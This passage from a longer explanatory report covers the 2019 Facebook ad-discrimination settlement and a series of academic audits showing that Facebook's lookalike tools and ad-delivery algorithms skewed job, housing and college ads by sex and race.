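Together they challenged the options for including and excluding people, the option to target a small area drawn on a map, and the lookalike tool. Facebook argued in court that advertisers were responsible for their own targeting and that Section 230 protected the company. The settlement did not resolve that argument and included no admission of liability. Facebook agreed to pay the groups a total of $5 million, according to Axios' *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads* (2019). Of this, National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) gave the four housing groups $1.95 million, plus $500,000 in Facebook ad credit. In return, the groups gave up any claim over Facebook's audience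 selection tools until the end of the agreement's three-year term, except claims to enforce the agreement.

The settlement's main remedy was a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads, with fewer targeting options. The ACLU's *Programmatic Relief*, an exhibit to the settlement, sets out the portal's rules.

| Tool | Rule in the new portal |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | No options |
| Location | No ZIP codes; at least a 15-mile radius around a city center, address or point on the map |
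| Interests, behaviour and other attributes | No option whose name describes a protected trait or appears to be associated with one; advertisers may include people but not exclude them |
| Lookalike audiences | No use of age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, "interested in", ZIP code or Facebook Groups |

The location rule was a response to the kind of ad ProPublica had bought in Brooklyn. A circle with a 15-mile radius covers about 700 square miles, roughly ten times the area of Brooklyn, so a landlord could no longer target only Brooklyn's white neighborhoods. The landlord could still center the circle on a distant, mostly white suburb. For housing ads, the parties could change the radius if it turned out to do nothing about segregation.

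The rule on interests was stricter than Washington's because it also covered names that only appeared to be associated with a protected trait, so "Chinese literature" would probably fail. The list of protected traits was also longer than in any federal statute and included citizenship, lawful source of income and political affiliation, so "very conservative" would fail too. But the test applied to an option's name, not to who was in its audience, so "mountain biking" would pass. The exhibit also had no clause limiting the customer lists an advertiser could upload.

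Facebook had to open the portal by September 30, 2019, and apply rules at least as strict to its other ad-buying tools by the end of the year. Advertisers had to declare that an ad was for housing, a job or credit, and Facebook had to search for undeclared ads with automated classifiers, human reviewers or both. The agreement acknowledged that the classifiers would miss some of these ads and wrongly flag others. The Markup's *Does Facebook Still Sell Discriminatory Ads* (2020) described the process: the advertiser clicks a button to report the type of ad, and Facebook removes certain options from the menu. Facebook also agreed to create a page where anyone could search current housing ads, whether or not the advertiser had targeted them. The later federal settlement, published by the Justice Department, confirms that Facebook had been publishing those ads there since December 2019. The page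 helps people who know to look for it, but people who aren't searching for a home will still see only the ads in their feeds.

### What the monitors could check

The National Fair Housing Alliance received a progress report and met with Facebook every six months, and it could object before Facebook added a targeting option. If the alliance suspected a violation, Facebook had 60 days to fix the problem. After that, the dispute went to a mediator and, if necessary, to the court.

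The groups could also create test ads, but only if they took steps to keep Facebook from publishing them, such as setting a start date two weeks away and then cancelling. Such a test shows whether Facebook has removed the age menu, but not who would have seen the ad. The information Facebook had to give the Alliance likewise covered which tools were available, "not how those audience selection tools are used".

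The agreement required Facebook to study how the modified lookalike tool affected ad delivery by gender, discuss the results with the Alliance, and consult outside experts about bias in its algorithms generally. Facebook then had to "consider" recommendations and feasible reforms, but did not have to adopt any. Either side could mark the information they exchanged as confidential. The parties evidently suspected that removing inputs might not be enough, but the agreement set no limit on how skewed an audience could be.

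### Testing Special Ad Audiences

Facebook named the modified lookalike tool Special Ad Audiences. Within months of its launch, *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the old version. The researchers used public records to build lists of 10,000 voters with a known demographic make-up, and uploaded each list to both tools. They asked each tool for the 1% of US users most similar to the list. They then ran the same bland ad for Google's search engine to both audiences and read Facebook's delivery reports.

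Facebook removed gender from the inputs to Special Ad Audiences, but the gender of the source list still strongly affected who saw the ads. With lookalike audiences, the people reached were over 99% men when the source list was all male and about 4% men when it was all female, a gap of roughly 95 percentage points. With Special Ad Audiences, the figures were over 95% and about 9%, a gap of roughly 86 points, or about nine-tenths as large. Ads shown to a lookalike audience built from a list of half men and half women still reached about 70% men, so some of the skew came from the auction or from ad delivery, which affected both tools alike.

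The results for age were similar. Lists of 18- to 24-year-olds produced audiences with an average age of about 22 under both tools, and lists of people over 65 produced audiences with average ages between 57 and 63.

For race, the researchers had to work from overlaps between audiences. They made source lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, and separate lists of 900,000 voters of each race for comparison. Facebook's portal estimates how many people an ad can reach in a day. In one example, the estimate was 81,000 for the large white list and 397,000 for a lookalike audience, and the second figure fell to 360,000 when they excluded the white list from that audience. The difference of 37,000 is about 46% of 81,000, so about 46% of the reachable white voters were in the lookalike audience. The full comparison gave these results:

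| Source list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad Audience | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad Audience | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The racial skew in this table, measured as a ratio, is slightly larger under the new tool. With the Black source list, for example, a Black voter was 3.8 times as likely as a white voter to be in the lookalike audience and 5.1 times as likely to be in the Special Ad Audience. But when Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 source lists of each race, the skew was slightly smaller under the new tool. The race results are weaker evidence than the gender and age results because they cover only voters in North Carolina, and most members of each audience lived elsewhere. Sapiezynski and colleagues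 called the race results suggestive rather than conclusive.

Few employers have a staff made up entirely of one sex, so the researchers also tried a more realistic case, acting as recruiters for Facebook itself. They generated every address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", more than 12 million in all, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. For comparison, they used 11,000 users matched from random American phone numbers. They built a Special Ad Audience from each list and ran a generic job ad to both at the same time and with the same budget. Men received 88% of the deliveries to the audience based on Facebook's employees, compared with 54% for the random one. Men aged 25 to 34 received 48%, compared with 15%. An employer therefore could not rely on the new tool to find people like its current staff without regard to age or sex.

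### Why removing a trait need not remove its effect

The settlement allowed the tool to use people's behaviour, such as the pages they liked and the apps they used. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 70% of women and 30% of men follow a certain page, and that several other pages have the same split. Among equal numbers of women and men who follow *k* of these pages, the share of women is:

$$P(\text{woman}) = \frac{0.7^k}{0.7^k + 0.3^k}$$

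Women make up 70% of the people who follow one of these pages, 93% of those who follow three and 99% of those who follow five, assuming that, within each sex, following one page doesn't change how likely a person is to follow another. If an advertiser uploads a list of women, they will tend to follow these pages, and the tool will look for other people who do too. It will find mostly women, even though it has no field for gender and the list isn't labeled as female. Facebook had far more than five signals to use. Alan Mislove, who co-wrote the study, told ProPublica that the algorithm appeared to rely on proxies of this kind.

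Facebook could also have removed the most revealing pages, but many weak signals can replace a few strong ones, and removing all of them would leave the tool with nothing to match on. Speicher and colleagues had suggested that the platform instead deliberately add similar people from under-represented groups to the audience. To do that, the platform has to know or estimate who belongs to which group, and the settlement took that information out of the tool.

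In August 2019 HUD proposed a defence to disparate impact claims for companies whose models did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected traits and validly predicted an outcome such as credit risk. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that their results showed the approach was flawed. The proposal was stricter than the settlement because it mentioned proxies, but in the example above no single page is a close proxy for gender. They also warned that advertisers using a skewed Special Ad Audience might break the law without knowing it, and that a court might deny Facebook Section 230 immunity because it helped build the audience.

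Facebook had said the new tool would use "similarities in online behavior and activity" and leave out categories such as age, gender and ZIP code. Sapiezynski and colleagues agreed that it worked that way and said Facebook had not violated the settlement. When ProPublica asked about the EEOC findings in September 2019, the company pointed to its recent changes and called preventing discrimination in these ads "an area we believe we lead the advertising industry". Even if true, that claim does not address the finding that the audiences remained skewed. Meta later gave up Special Ad Audiences under its 2022 settlement with the US government.

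The 2019 settlement also barely changed how Facebook itself chose who saw an ad. ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* describes an ad for drivers that Dolese Bros. placed through the new portal. The company had no gender preference, yet 87% of the more than 20,000 people who saw the ad were men, though a single ad can't show why. HUD had already charged Facebook in March 2019, days after the settlement, with housing discrimination in both ad targeting and ad delivery.

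## The 2019 experiment on Facebook's ad delivery

Facebook responded to the housing charge by saying that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's ad delivery system created discrimination. Researchers had suspected that it might, but nobody outside Facebook had separated the platform's choices from the advertiser's. Within a week, on April 3, 2019, Ali and colleagues published an attempt to separate them. They had spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which Facebook showed millions of times. They had not targeted any of the ads at a particular sex or race.

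### How the team ran the ads

The researchers bought their ads as any other advertiser would. To reach a random cross-section of users, they generated 20 lists of a million possible North American phone numbers each and uploaded them to Facebook, which matched about 220,000 users on each list. Using separate lists kept the team's own ads from bidding against each other for the same people. The team also repeated some experiments with all adult US users as the target, in case the lists had caused the results.

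Most of the ads had a budget of $20 a day and ran for about six hours, and ads being compared always ran at the same time. The usual objective was "Traffic", under which Facebook tries to find people who will click on the link. The researchers' software fetched the latest delivery figures every two minutes so that they could see whether a skew was there from the start or grew as clicks came in. They counted people reached rather than impressions. Each ad linked to a real page on its subject, such as a job-listing site.

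### Inferring race from voter records

Facebook's reports left out race, so the team inferred it from location. Using the same North Carolina voter records as Speicher and colleagues, the team chose white voters from one part of the state and Black voters from another and uploaded both groups as a single target audience. Facebook then reported how many people the ad had reached in each television market, and the team used those counts to estimate how many were white and how many were Black.

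| Audience | Voters from Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington | Voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other markets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 white | 400,000 Black |
| B | 400,000 Black | 400,000 white |
| C | 900,002 white | 892,097 Black |

If an ad aimed at audience A reached 300 people in Raleigh and 700 in Charlotte, the team counted 70% of its viewers as Black.

Some voters had moved or were traveling. About 10% of delivery fell outside all the chosen markets, and the team could not assign a race to those viewers. (The first version of the paper put this figure at 40% to 50% by mistake.) A more worrying error is a voter who has moved from one set of markets to the other, because the method then records the wrong race. If a share *e* of each group has done so, and *p* is the true share of Black viewers, the measured share is:

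$$p_{\text{measured}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

If the true shares for two ads are 80% and 40% and *e* is 5%, the measured shares are 77% and 41%, so a 40-point gap is measured as 36 points. Errors that affect both groups and both ads equally reduce the measured skew but don't create any.

Regional differences in taste can also distort the racial results. If people in Charlotte like an ad more than people in Raleigh do, whatever their race, the ad will seem to favor Black users in audience A and white users in audience B. Running it to both audiences and combining the results cancels the effect. The team did this for its housing ads but ran its job ads only to audience C, where race and region coincide completely, so the racial figures for the job ads are less reliable than those for housing.

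### Women cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker had already pointed to price as a cause of skew. Their Facebook ad read "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and targeted all adults in 191 countries. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with men receiving 45% more impressions than women.

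They then looked for reasons for the gap. Women made up 54% of Facebook's US users, so it was not due to a shortage of women on the site, and it was no larger in countries where women had less schooling or were less likely to work. Women who saw the ad also clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%). This is some evidence that Facebook had not learned to predict fewer clicks from women, but it doesn't rule that out, because Facebook chose which women saw the ad. If it picked only the women most likely to click, their click rate would be high even if its predictions for most women were low.

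Price was a better explanation. The bids Facebook suggested to advertisers averaged 45 cents overall and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. For women aged 25 to 44, the difference was 10 to 13 cents. Data from an online retailer suggested a reason for the higher bids. Women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart, so their clicks were worth more to the retailer.

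The prices the careers website paid don't show this difference, since a click cost almost exactly 12.1 cents for either sex. Lambrecht and Tucker argued that the site had set one maximum bid for everybody and so would have lost the more expensive auctions for women. Lost auctions don't count toward the average price paid. Their explanation is plausible, but they could not observe the lost auctions, and they called their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Smaller US campaigns on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men than women. On Instagram, men received 86% of the impressions broken down by sex, but they also clicked more, so price may not be the whole reason.

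Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same ad to the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50, several times at each level. At the lowest budgets, over 55% of the people who saw the ad were men, and at high budgets, under 45% were. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when they targeted all US users and −0.73 when they used the phone-number lists (−1 is a perfectly straight downward line). One would expect this pattern if women cost more to reach.

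But a skew can also arise without a difference in price. In *STEM and teens* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2019), a field experiment with ads for high school students, girls received on average 24 fewer impressions than boys, although both cost the same to reach.

### What the picture does

To test the effect of an ad's content, Ali and colleagues kept the budget fixed and ran two ads, one about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics, with the same neutral targeting. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men on average and over 80% in some runs, while the cosmetics ad's audience was over 90% women.

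The researchers then tested how each part of the ads affected who saw them. Ads with no headline, text or picture, only a link to bodybuilding.com or the women's magazine site elle.com, reached audiences that were 48% and 40% men, respectively. Adding the text or headline changed these shares little, but adding the picture changed them to 91% and 5%.

Swapping the two pictures weakened the skew but did not remove it. An ad with cosmetics text and a bodybuilding picture reached men and women about equally, while one with bodybuilding text and a cosmetics picture went mainly to women. Facebook evidently used both the text and the picture, but the team could not work out how it combined them.

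The timing suggested that viewers' reactions did not cause the skew. The skew appeared in the earliest delivery figures, before many people could have clicked. When the team swapped the pictures on two ads that had been running for six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour. The rates at which men and women clicked on the ads had not changed significantly, so learning from clicks on these ads would not explain the reversal.

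### Pictures that people could not see

This still left room for doubt, because the researchers saw only their own delivery reports and Facebook might have reacted to something they hadn't recorded. So they looked for two ads that a computer could tell apart but that looked the same to people.

Many image files store a transparency value for every pixel. The researchers took five pictures that they thought would appeal mostly to men and five that they thought would appeal mostly to women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. Facebook detected completely transparent copies as duplicates and refused the upload. The 98% transparent files still contained the original picture's data, but Facebook displayed them on a white background, so users saw a white square. The researchers checked this by sending the ads to their own accounts. They then ran the ten original pictures, the ten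 transparent copies and five plain white images at the same time, with the same headline, text and link.

| Target audience | Pictures expected to appeal to men | Pictures expected to appeal to women |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-number lists | over 43% men | 39% men |
| All adult US users | 58% men | 44% men |

Delivery skewed as much for the transparent copies as for the visible originals, with no statistically detectable difference between them. Among all US users, the difference in delivery between the two kinds of transparent picture had a Z value over 10, above the team's threshold of 2.576.

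The white squares looked identical to users, so men and women could not have responded differently to the hidden pictures except by chance. The difference in audience must therefore have come from something that read the file, which at Facebook's scale was almost certainly automatic image-classification software. The team did not know exactly how the software worked. It may have read the original file or picked up faint traces of the picture in the nearly white version.

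The experiment doesn't show how the classifier learned to predict which images appeal to men. It may well have learned from how men and women responded to earlier ads with similar pictures. The test rules out the more innocent explanation for Facebook, that it was following the reactions of people who saw this particular ad. Women who weren't shown the ad lost their chance to see it before anyone had clicked on it.

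Most of the same researchers later tried a similar method on political advertising, using ads that looked the same to users but carried different content for the software. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* reports that Facebook delivered ads for Donald Trump mostly to conservatives and ads for Bernie Sanders mostly to liberals, even though the targeting was the same. Showing users an ad from the other side cost two to three times as much as showing them one they agreed with. The auction rule would produce such a difference, since an ad with a lower predicted response needs a higher bid to win. Price and predicted relevance are therefore not fully separate causes, because a low prediction makes a person expensive for one advertiser even if she is cheap for others. Braun and Schwartz (2024) go further and call relevance "the elemental driver of divergent delivery", where divergent delivery means that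 different ads reach different mixes of people.

### Job and housing ads

The team deliberately limited most of its experiments to ads on subjects such as cosmetics, where nobody has a legal claim. It ran job and housing ads only to check whether the same effects appeared there.

The researchers made job ads for eleven occupations, with five versions of each: four picturing a person (a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman) and one with nobody. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and budget. The combined audience for the five lumber ads was 90% men and 72% white. The audience was 85% women for the supermarket cashier ads, 75% Black for the taxi driver ads, and over 65% women and over 75% Black for the janitor ads.

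Rival bids can't explain these differences, because every ad faced the same competitors for the same people on the same day. Eleven occupations make 55 pairs to compare, so a few would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore divided their 1% threshold by 55, so a difference counted only if chance would produce it at most about once in 5,000 times. Most of the differences met this stricter threshold.

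The housing ads were for cheap or luxury homes, either to rent or to buy. Each ad linked to real listings in North Carolina and ran for 12 hours. The audiences showed little skew by sex, but their racial makeup ranged from 51% Black for cheap houses for sale to about 73% Black for luxury rentals.

The team also ran a plain ad for Google's home page to the same voters, and its audience was about 72% Black, similar to the second figure. Against that baseline, the ads for cheap houses stood out because they reached fewer Black users than a neutral ad did. A baseline of 50%, the Black share of the uploaded lists, would have made the second figure look like the extreme one instead. The lists are a poor guide because Black and white voters may differ in how many have Facebook accounts, when they use Facebook, and how much other advertisers bid to reach them. The researchers therefore claimed a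 skew only where two ads with the same settings had reached different audiences.

A simple explanation based on income doesn't fit the result either, because the luxury ad had the larger share of Black viewers. The researchers could not determine which feature of the ads was responsible. All their lumber ads reached mostly white men, but they did not claim that every employer's lumber ad would, or that a skew was wrong in itself. They did think that real employers and landlords were probably getting similar results, because the skew was so large in such a small set of ads.

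### The people in the picture

Four of the five versions of each job ad showed a person, so the 2019 data could in principle have revealed whether that person's race or sex affected who saw the ad. The results were inconclusive. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues later designed a study to address that question, spent over $2,800 on ads, and reported the results in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022). Two of the 2019 researchers, Mislove and Sapiezynski, took part.

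The researchers improved the method for inferring race. They drew voters from Florida and North Carolina instead of neighboring parts of one state, ran each ad to two mirrored audiences, and found that less than 1% of delivery fell outside the two states. The first ads promoted a career guide and differed only in the photograph, one of 100 stock pictures balanced by age, sex and race. The audience was 73.8% Black when the person pictured was Black and 56.3% Black when the person was white.

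Sex did not follow the same pattern, as pictures of women reached slightly fewer women than pictures of men did. This was partly because Facebook showed pictures of younger women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over. Women made up 59.4% of the audience for pictures of children, compared with 48% to 52% for pictures of other age groups.

Stock photographs also differ in lighting, clothes and expression, and the software might have responded to any of these. So the researchers used StyleGAN 2, a program that generates realistic faces of people who don't exist. They generated 50,000 faces, used a second program to label each by apparent age, sex and race, and worked out which changes inside the generator altered each label. They could then make the same "person" older, or Black instead of white, while changing little else, though making a face more feminine also tended to make it smile.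 The generated pictures of Black adults reached an audience that was 81% Black, and those of white adults reached one that was 50% Black. This gap was wider than in the stock-photo test, but the results are not directly comparable because the second test was limited to users under 45. When the researchers repeated the stock-photo test with a similar age limit, the gap was about as wide as with the generated faces.

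To test whether differences in wealth explained the racial difference, the researchers rebuilt their target audiences so that Black and white voters came from ZIP codes with the same distribution of poverty. Pictures of Black people still raised the Black share of the actual audience by about 8 percentage points. Facebook rejected 44 of the 100 pictures in this test, though it had accepted them all before, and the final analysis used only 24. With so few ads, the test can't show how much of the original gap poverty explains.

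The effect was smaller for job ads. The team used the same eleven occupations as in 2019 and added a generated face to a picture of each workplace. Replacing a white face with a Black one raised the Black share of the audience by 10.5 points on average, 14.1 points for women's faces and 7.0 for men's. The sex of the face made no measurable difference. The audience for one lumber ad was 55% Black when the picture showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man.

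The team had told Facebook that these were job ads, so the restrictions from the 2019 settlement applied to them. An employer who wanted more Black applicants could no longer target Black users but could still influence delivery through the choice of photograph. An employer who used a picture of a white man out of habit would reach fewer Black users, probably without noticing.

### Clicks, interest and the size of the evidence

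The team set all the 2019 job and housing ads to seek people who would click. An employer who does that and also leaves the targeting open gives Facebook two instructions that can conflict, and Facebook could fairly say that it followed one of them. The results for the transparent pictures weaken this defense. The team ran those ads with the "Reach" objective, which seeks as many viewers as possible rather than clicks, and the audiences were still skewed. However, the team did not run the job ads that way, so the study does not show whether the lumber ads would have reached 90% men or, say, 65% with that objective.

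A related objection is that men may be more interested in lumber jobs. The researchers thought that relevance prediction working as intended could explain the results for their music ads, where a list of country albums reached an 80% white audience and a list of hip-hop albums a 13% white one. The same may be true of some of the job ads. The 2019 study did not measure interest among people who never saw the ads and, unlike later audits, did not control for qualifications.

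But even a prediction that is right about most women is wrong about some of them, and those women lose more when the ad they miss is for a job than when it is for an album. Facebook users could delete some of the interests the company had assigned to them, but they could not see or correct a guess that they were *not* interested in something, such as work at a lumber yard. Korolova, one of the 2019 researchers, made a similar argument to The Intercept (2021) about a later audit. She agreed that users' past clicks might explain a skew, but said that if so, Facebook "may be overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach" in its own long-term business interest.

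Ads for eleven occupations, shown to one set of North Carolina voters on a single day, are enough to prove that large skews can happen but far too few to estimate how often they do. The 2022 job ads give the findings some support. They covered the same occupations but went to different voters, and their delivery again differed clearly between industries by race and sex. Janitor ads, for example, again went disproportionately to Black women. Regional taste might have explained the racial differences in 2019, but it can't explain those in 2022 because the ads ran to mirrored audiences.

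### Why tighter targeting rules could make delivery matter more

In both the budget test and the transparent-picture test, the effect was stronger when the team targeted all US users instead of the phone-number lists. The gap between the two kinds of picture grew from about 4 points to 14. With more people to choose from, Facebook could find more of those it predicted would suit the ad. The 2019 settlement had just removed options for narrowing an audience, and Ali and colleagues warned that if advertisers responded by targeting larger groups, Facebook's own choices would have a greater effect on who saw their ads.

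An advertiser who noticed a skew had few ways to correct it. One was budget splitting, which replaces a single campaign with several, each with its own budget and aimed at one demographic group. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with their careers ad, but Facebook refused to run it because a job ad could not target a single sex. Facebook can't have enforced that rule very consistently, because the EEOC later found reasonable cause to believe that several employers had used Facebook ads to exclude women. After the settlement, the portal for job ads no longer offered targeting by sex.

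Ali and colleagues suggested that Facebook could show job and housing ads to a random sample of the targeted audience, or move them to a separate listing that users search. They also suggested letting advertisers set a demographic goal, or building a fairness rule into the delivery algorithm. They warned that switching off relevance prediction would not be enough by itself, because women would still cost more to reach.

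In MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019), a Facebook spokesperson called the recent changes to the company's targeting tools "only a first step". The company added that it had been looking at its delivery system with academics and civil rights experts and was "exploring more changes". In that statement, Facebook did not repeat its earlier claim about the lack of evidence, dispute the results, or promise any particular change to delivery. It asked the researchers to label their racial figures as estimates, which they did. After the 2022 study, Meta told Gizmodo that the findings pointed to an industry-wide concern and that it was "building technology designed to help address these issues".

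## Audits of job and college ads designed around legal tests

If Facebook shows a lumber job mostly to men, it can argue under Title VII's defense for job-related practices that most people qualified for lumber work are men. The 2019 experiment could not test this argument because lumber yards and supermarkets look for different skills. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed an experiment that could test it.

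Their paper bases the objection on Title VII's exception for a "bona fide occupational qualification". That narrow exception covers jobs for which a person's sex is itself a requirement, such as playing a female role. A skill or license that more men than women have fits better under the rule on job-related practices. The experiment is useful under either rule because it is designed to make qualifications equal.

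### Similar jobs at companies with different workforces

The researchers looked for pairs of jobs that ask for much the same abilities at companies that employ different proportions of men and women.

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% men) | Instacart (over 50% women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% women overall, perhaps 14% in technical jobs) | Netflix (35% women in technical jobs) |
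| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women at car dealers generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women at jewelry stores generally) |

Some of these figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a pay report on British stores, although the ads were for jobs in North Carolina. But the test depends only on the direction of the difference, not its size. If Facebook's software has learned who usually does these jobs, it should show the Instacart ad to relatively more women than the Domino's ad.

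As in 2019, both ads in a pair ran at the same time and targeted the same audience. The two jobs also require similar qualifications, so a difference in qualifications can't explain a difference in who sees the ads.

The researchers ran the ads in February 2021 on Facebook and on LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional networking site. Each ad had neutral text and a company logo or a picture of an office, and linked to a real job opening. It had a $50 budget and ran for up to a day. Each pair ran to three different audiences of North Carolina voters, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. The ads cost almost $5,000 in all.

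### The driver ads on LinkedIn

LinkedIn's reports leave out gender, so the researchers inferred it from location, much as the 2019 team had inferred race. They uploaded men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half. In one run, they could assign 474 impressions of the Domino's ad, 233 of them to women, and 426 impressions of the Instacart ad, 232 of them to women. The shares are 49.2% and 54.5%. The test for two proportions gives:

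$$Z = \frac{0.545-0.492}{\sqrt{0.517\times 0.483\left(\frac{1}{426}+\frac{1}{474}\right)}} \approx 1.6$$

Here 0.517 is the share of women in both audiences together. The researchers required a Z above 1.96, the threshold for 95% confidence, so this run does not count as evidence of skew. The published counts for the same audience give these results for all three jobs:

| Pair on LinkedIn | Women, employer with more men | Women, employer with more women | Z |
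|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's and Instacart | 49.2% | 54.5% | 1.6 |
| Nvidia and Netflix | 52.7% | 53.1% | 0.1 |
| Leith and Reeds | 52.5% | 46.4% | −1.6 |

The differences don't consistently match the gender makeup of the workforces, and the difference for the sales pair runs in the opposite direction. But the samples were too small to detect much, since the gap between the driver ads would have had to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to pass the test. LinkedIn also withholds the location when two or fewer people in a county see an ad, so 31% to 44% of the impressions couldn't be assigned a gender. As in the 2019 study, people who had moved would also make a real gap look smaller.

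### What the contrast with Facebook shows

Facebook reports gender directly. All nine Facebook runs, three for each job, showed a significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant skew. The exception was a sales run with a Z of 2.15. The paper calls the direction of this skew unexpected but also says that more women saw the Reeds ad, as the researchers had predicted, so the direction is unclear.

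For the sales ads on Facebook, Z was 11 or more. If about half of each ad's impressions went to women, a Z of 11 means a gap of 17 percentage points with 2,000 impressions per ad, or 11 points with 5,000. A gap that large would probably have been visible even in LinkedIn's small samples. The test treats impressions as independent, but one person may see an ad several times, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula calculates. This matters for the LinkedIn result of 2.15 but makes little difference for a Z of 11.

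The LinkedIn runs are therefore a useful check on the method, because a skew caused by the design itself, such as by how the researchers wrote the ads, should have appeared on both sites. The runs also suggest that a large platform can deliver job ads without a large gender skew, though they don't rule out smaller skews on LinkedIn.

The results also do not explain the difference between Facebook and LinkedIn. Korolova, quoted by meadowlakeNOW, thought that LinkedIn might be doing more to limit bias or that Facebook might be better at picking up real-world patterns. LinkedIn had published work on fairness in some of its recommendation systems but, as far as the researchers knew, had made no similar claims about its ads. In DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads* (2021), LinkedIn said the findings agreed with its own internal review.

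### Asking for applicants or for viewers

In these runs, the researchers asked both platforms to find people likely to act on the ad, an objective Facebook calls "Conversions". An employer who wants applications would probably choose this objective, and Facebook could again say it was following instructions.

The researchers repeated the Facebook runs with the "Reach" objective, which maximizes the number of viewers. Seven of the nine runs still showed a significant skew, although the gaps were smaller. The skew therefore does not depend on an employer asking for applicants, a question the 2019 study left open because its job ads all sought clicks. Asking for applicants may increase the skew, but the size of the increase is less certain because the researchers ran the two objectives at different times and mostly to different audiences.

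Imana and colleagues argue that Facebook is responsible for any skew under the Reach objective, but they leave open whether it is responsible under the Conversions objective. The employer chose that objective, which may help Facebook claim immunity under Section 230, but Facebook decides how its software optimizes for that objective.

### Qualification and interest

Sapiezynski, who worked on the 2019 study but not this one, called the design "very clean" in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). He accepted that selling cars might require different qualifications from selling jewelry, but thought the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries was negligible. His conclusion that Facebook could no longer defend the skew in law goes too far, because it is still unsettled whether Title VII applies to a platform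 that sells job ads.

The design also controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women might click more often on an Instacart ad because more of them shop there, and Facebook's software might have learned this. A company spokesperson replied that the system uses many signals to show people ads "they will be most interested in", and that the company understood the concerns and had teams working on fairness in ads. Korolova answered in DW that the user has not expressed any interest or lack of it, and that Facebook has decided for her whether she is likely to respond.

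Predicted clicks are a weaker excuse for an employer than a missing license, because they have little to do with whether someone can do the job. But audits of this kind cannot show whether a court would accept predicted clicks as an excuse, or whether past clicks cause the skew in ad delivery.

Korolova told MIT Technology Review that she had noticed no change in ad delivery since 2019 and that Facebook had not taken up her offer to help. In earlier interviews, the company had said that litigation prevented it from discussing details of its work on the problem. Its ads team had blamed technical difficulties for slow progress. Sapiezynski replied that Facebook could turn off algorithmic delivery for housing, job and credit ads in the meantime, although price would still affect who saw the ads, as the 2019 researchers had warned.

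### For-profit and public colleges

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examined the risk that Black users see too many ads for for-profit colleges, whereas the concern with job ads is that a group will see too few. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Earlier research had found that students at for-profit colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere, and critics had accused these colleges of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. If Meta's software has learned from such targeting, it might keep showing the ads to Black users even after a college stops targeting them. Meta had begun to adjust delivery for housing, job and credit ads under its 2022 settlement, but not for education ads.

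The researchers again looked for similar opportunities with different histories. They chose four-year colleges that admit about half or more of their applicants, so that differences in school records would matter little. All of the colleges offered part-time degrees online, which made their location matter less. Each had at least 5,000 students and was already advertising with Meta, so the software had data to learn from.

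| For-profit college | Black / white students | Public college | Black / white students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer | 79% / 13% | Colorado State | 7% / 64% |
| American InterContinental | 29% / 26% | Fort Hays State | 2% / 50% |
| Monroe | 42% / 3% | Arizona State | 7% / 58% |

They ran each ad for one day between April 2023 and April 2024, with a $50 budget and the objective of bringing visitors to the college's website. The first set of ads had nearly identical text and showed a campus or logo but no people. To measure delivery by race, the researchers used the 2019 method, with an audience of 15,000 Black voters from one part of North Carolina and 15,000 white voters from another. They then repeated each test with the regions reversed.

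In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad, and the difference was significant in five. The exception was one of the two tests of American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the pair whose shares of Black students differ least. The significance threshold was fairly low, a Z of 1.64, because the researchers tested only for a skew in the direction they expected. But the five results remained significant after Holm's correction, which guards against chance findings across the six tests by requiring a p-value below 0.05/6 for the strongest result, 0.05/5 for the next, and so on.

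The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own ads. Most of the people in the for-profit colleges' ads appeared to be Black and most of those in the public colleges' ads appeared to be white, so the researchers chose one typical ad for each college. The skew grew for every pair. In one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points. The colleges share responsibility for this increase because they chose the faces. Kaplan and colleagues had already shown that the race of the person pictured affects who sees an ad.

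Further tests that used states instead of regions show why the pairing matters. One for-profit college's ad reached an audience that was about 52% Black with one arrangement of states and 70% Black with the reverse. Neither figure alone shows how much the college affected the audience's racial makeup.

### Colleges that had faced legal action

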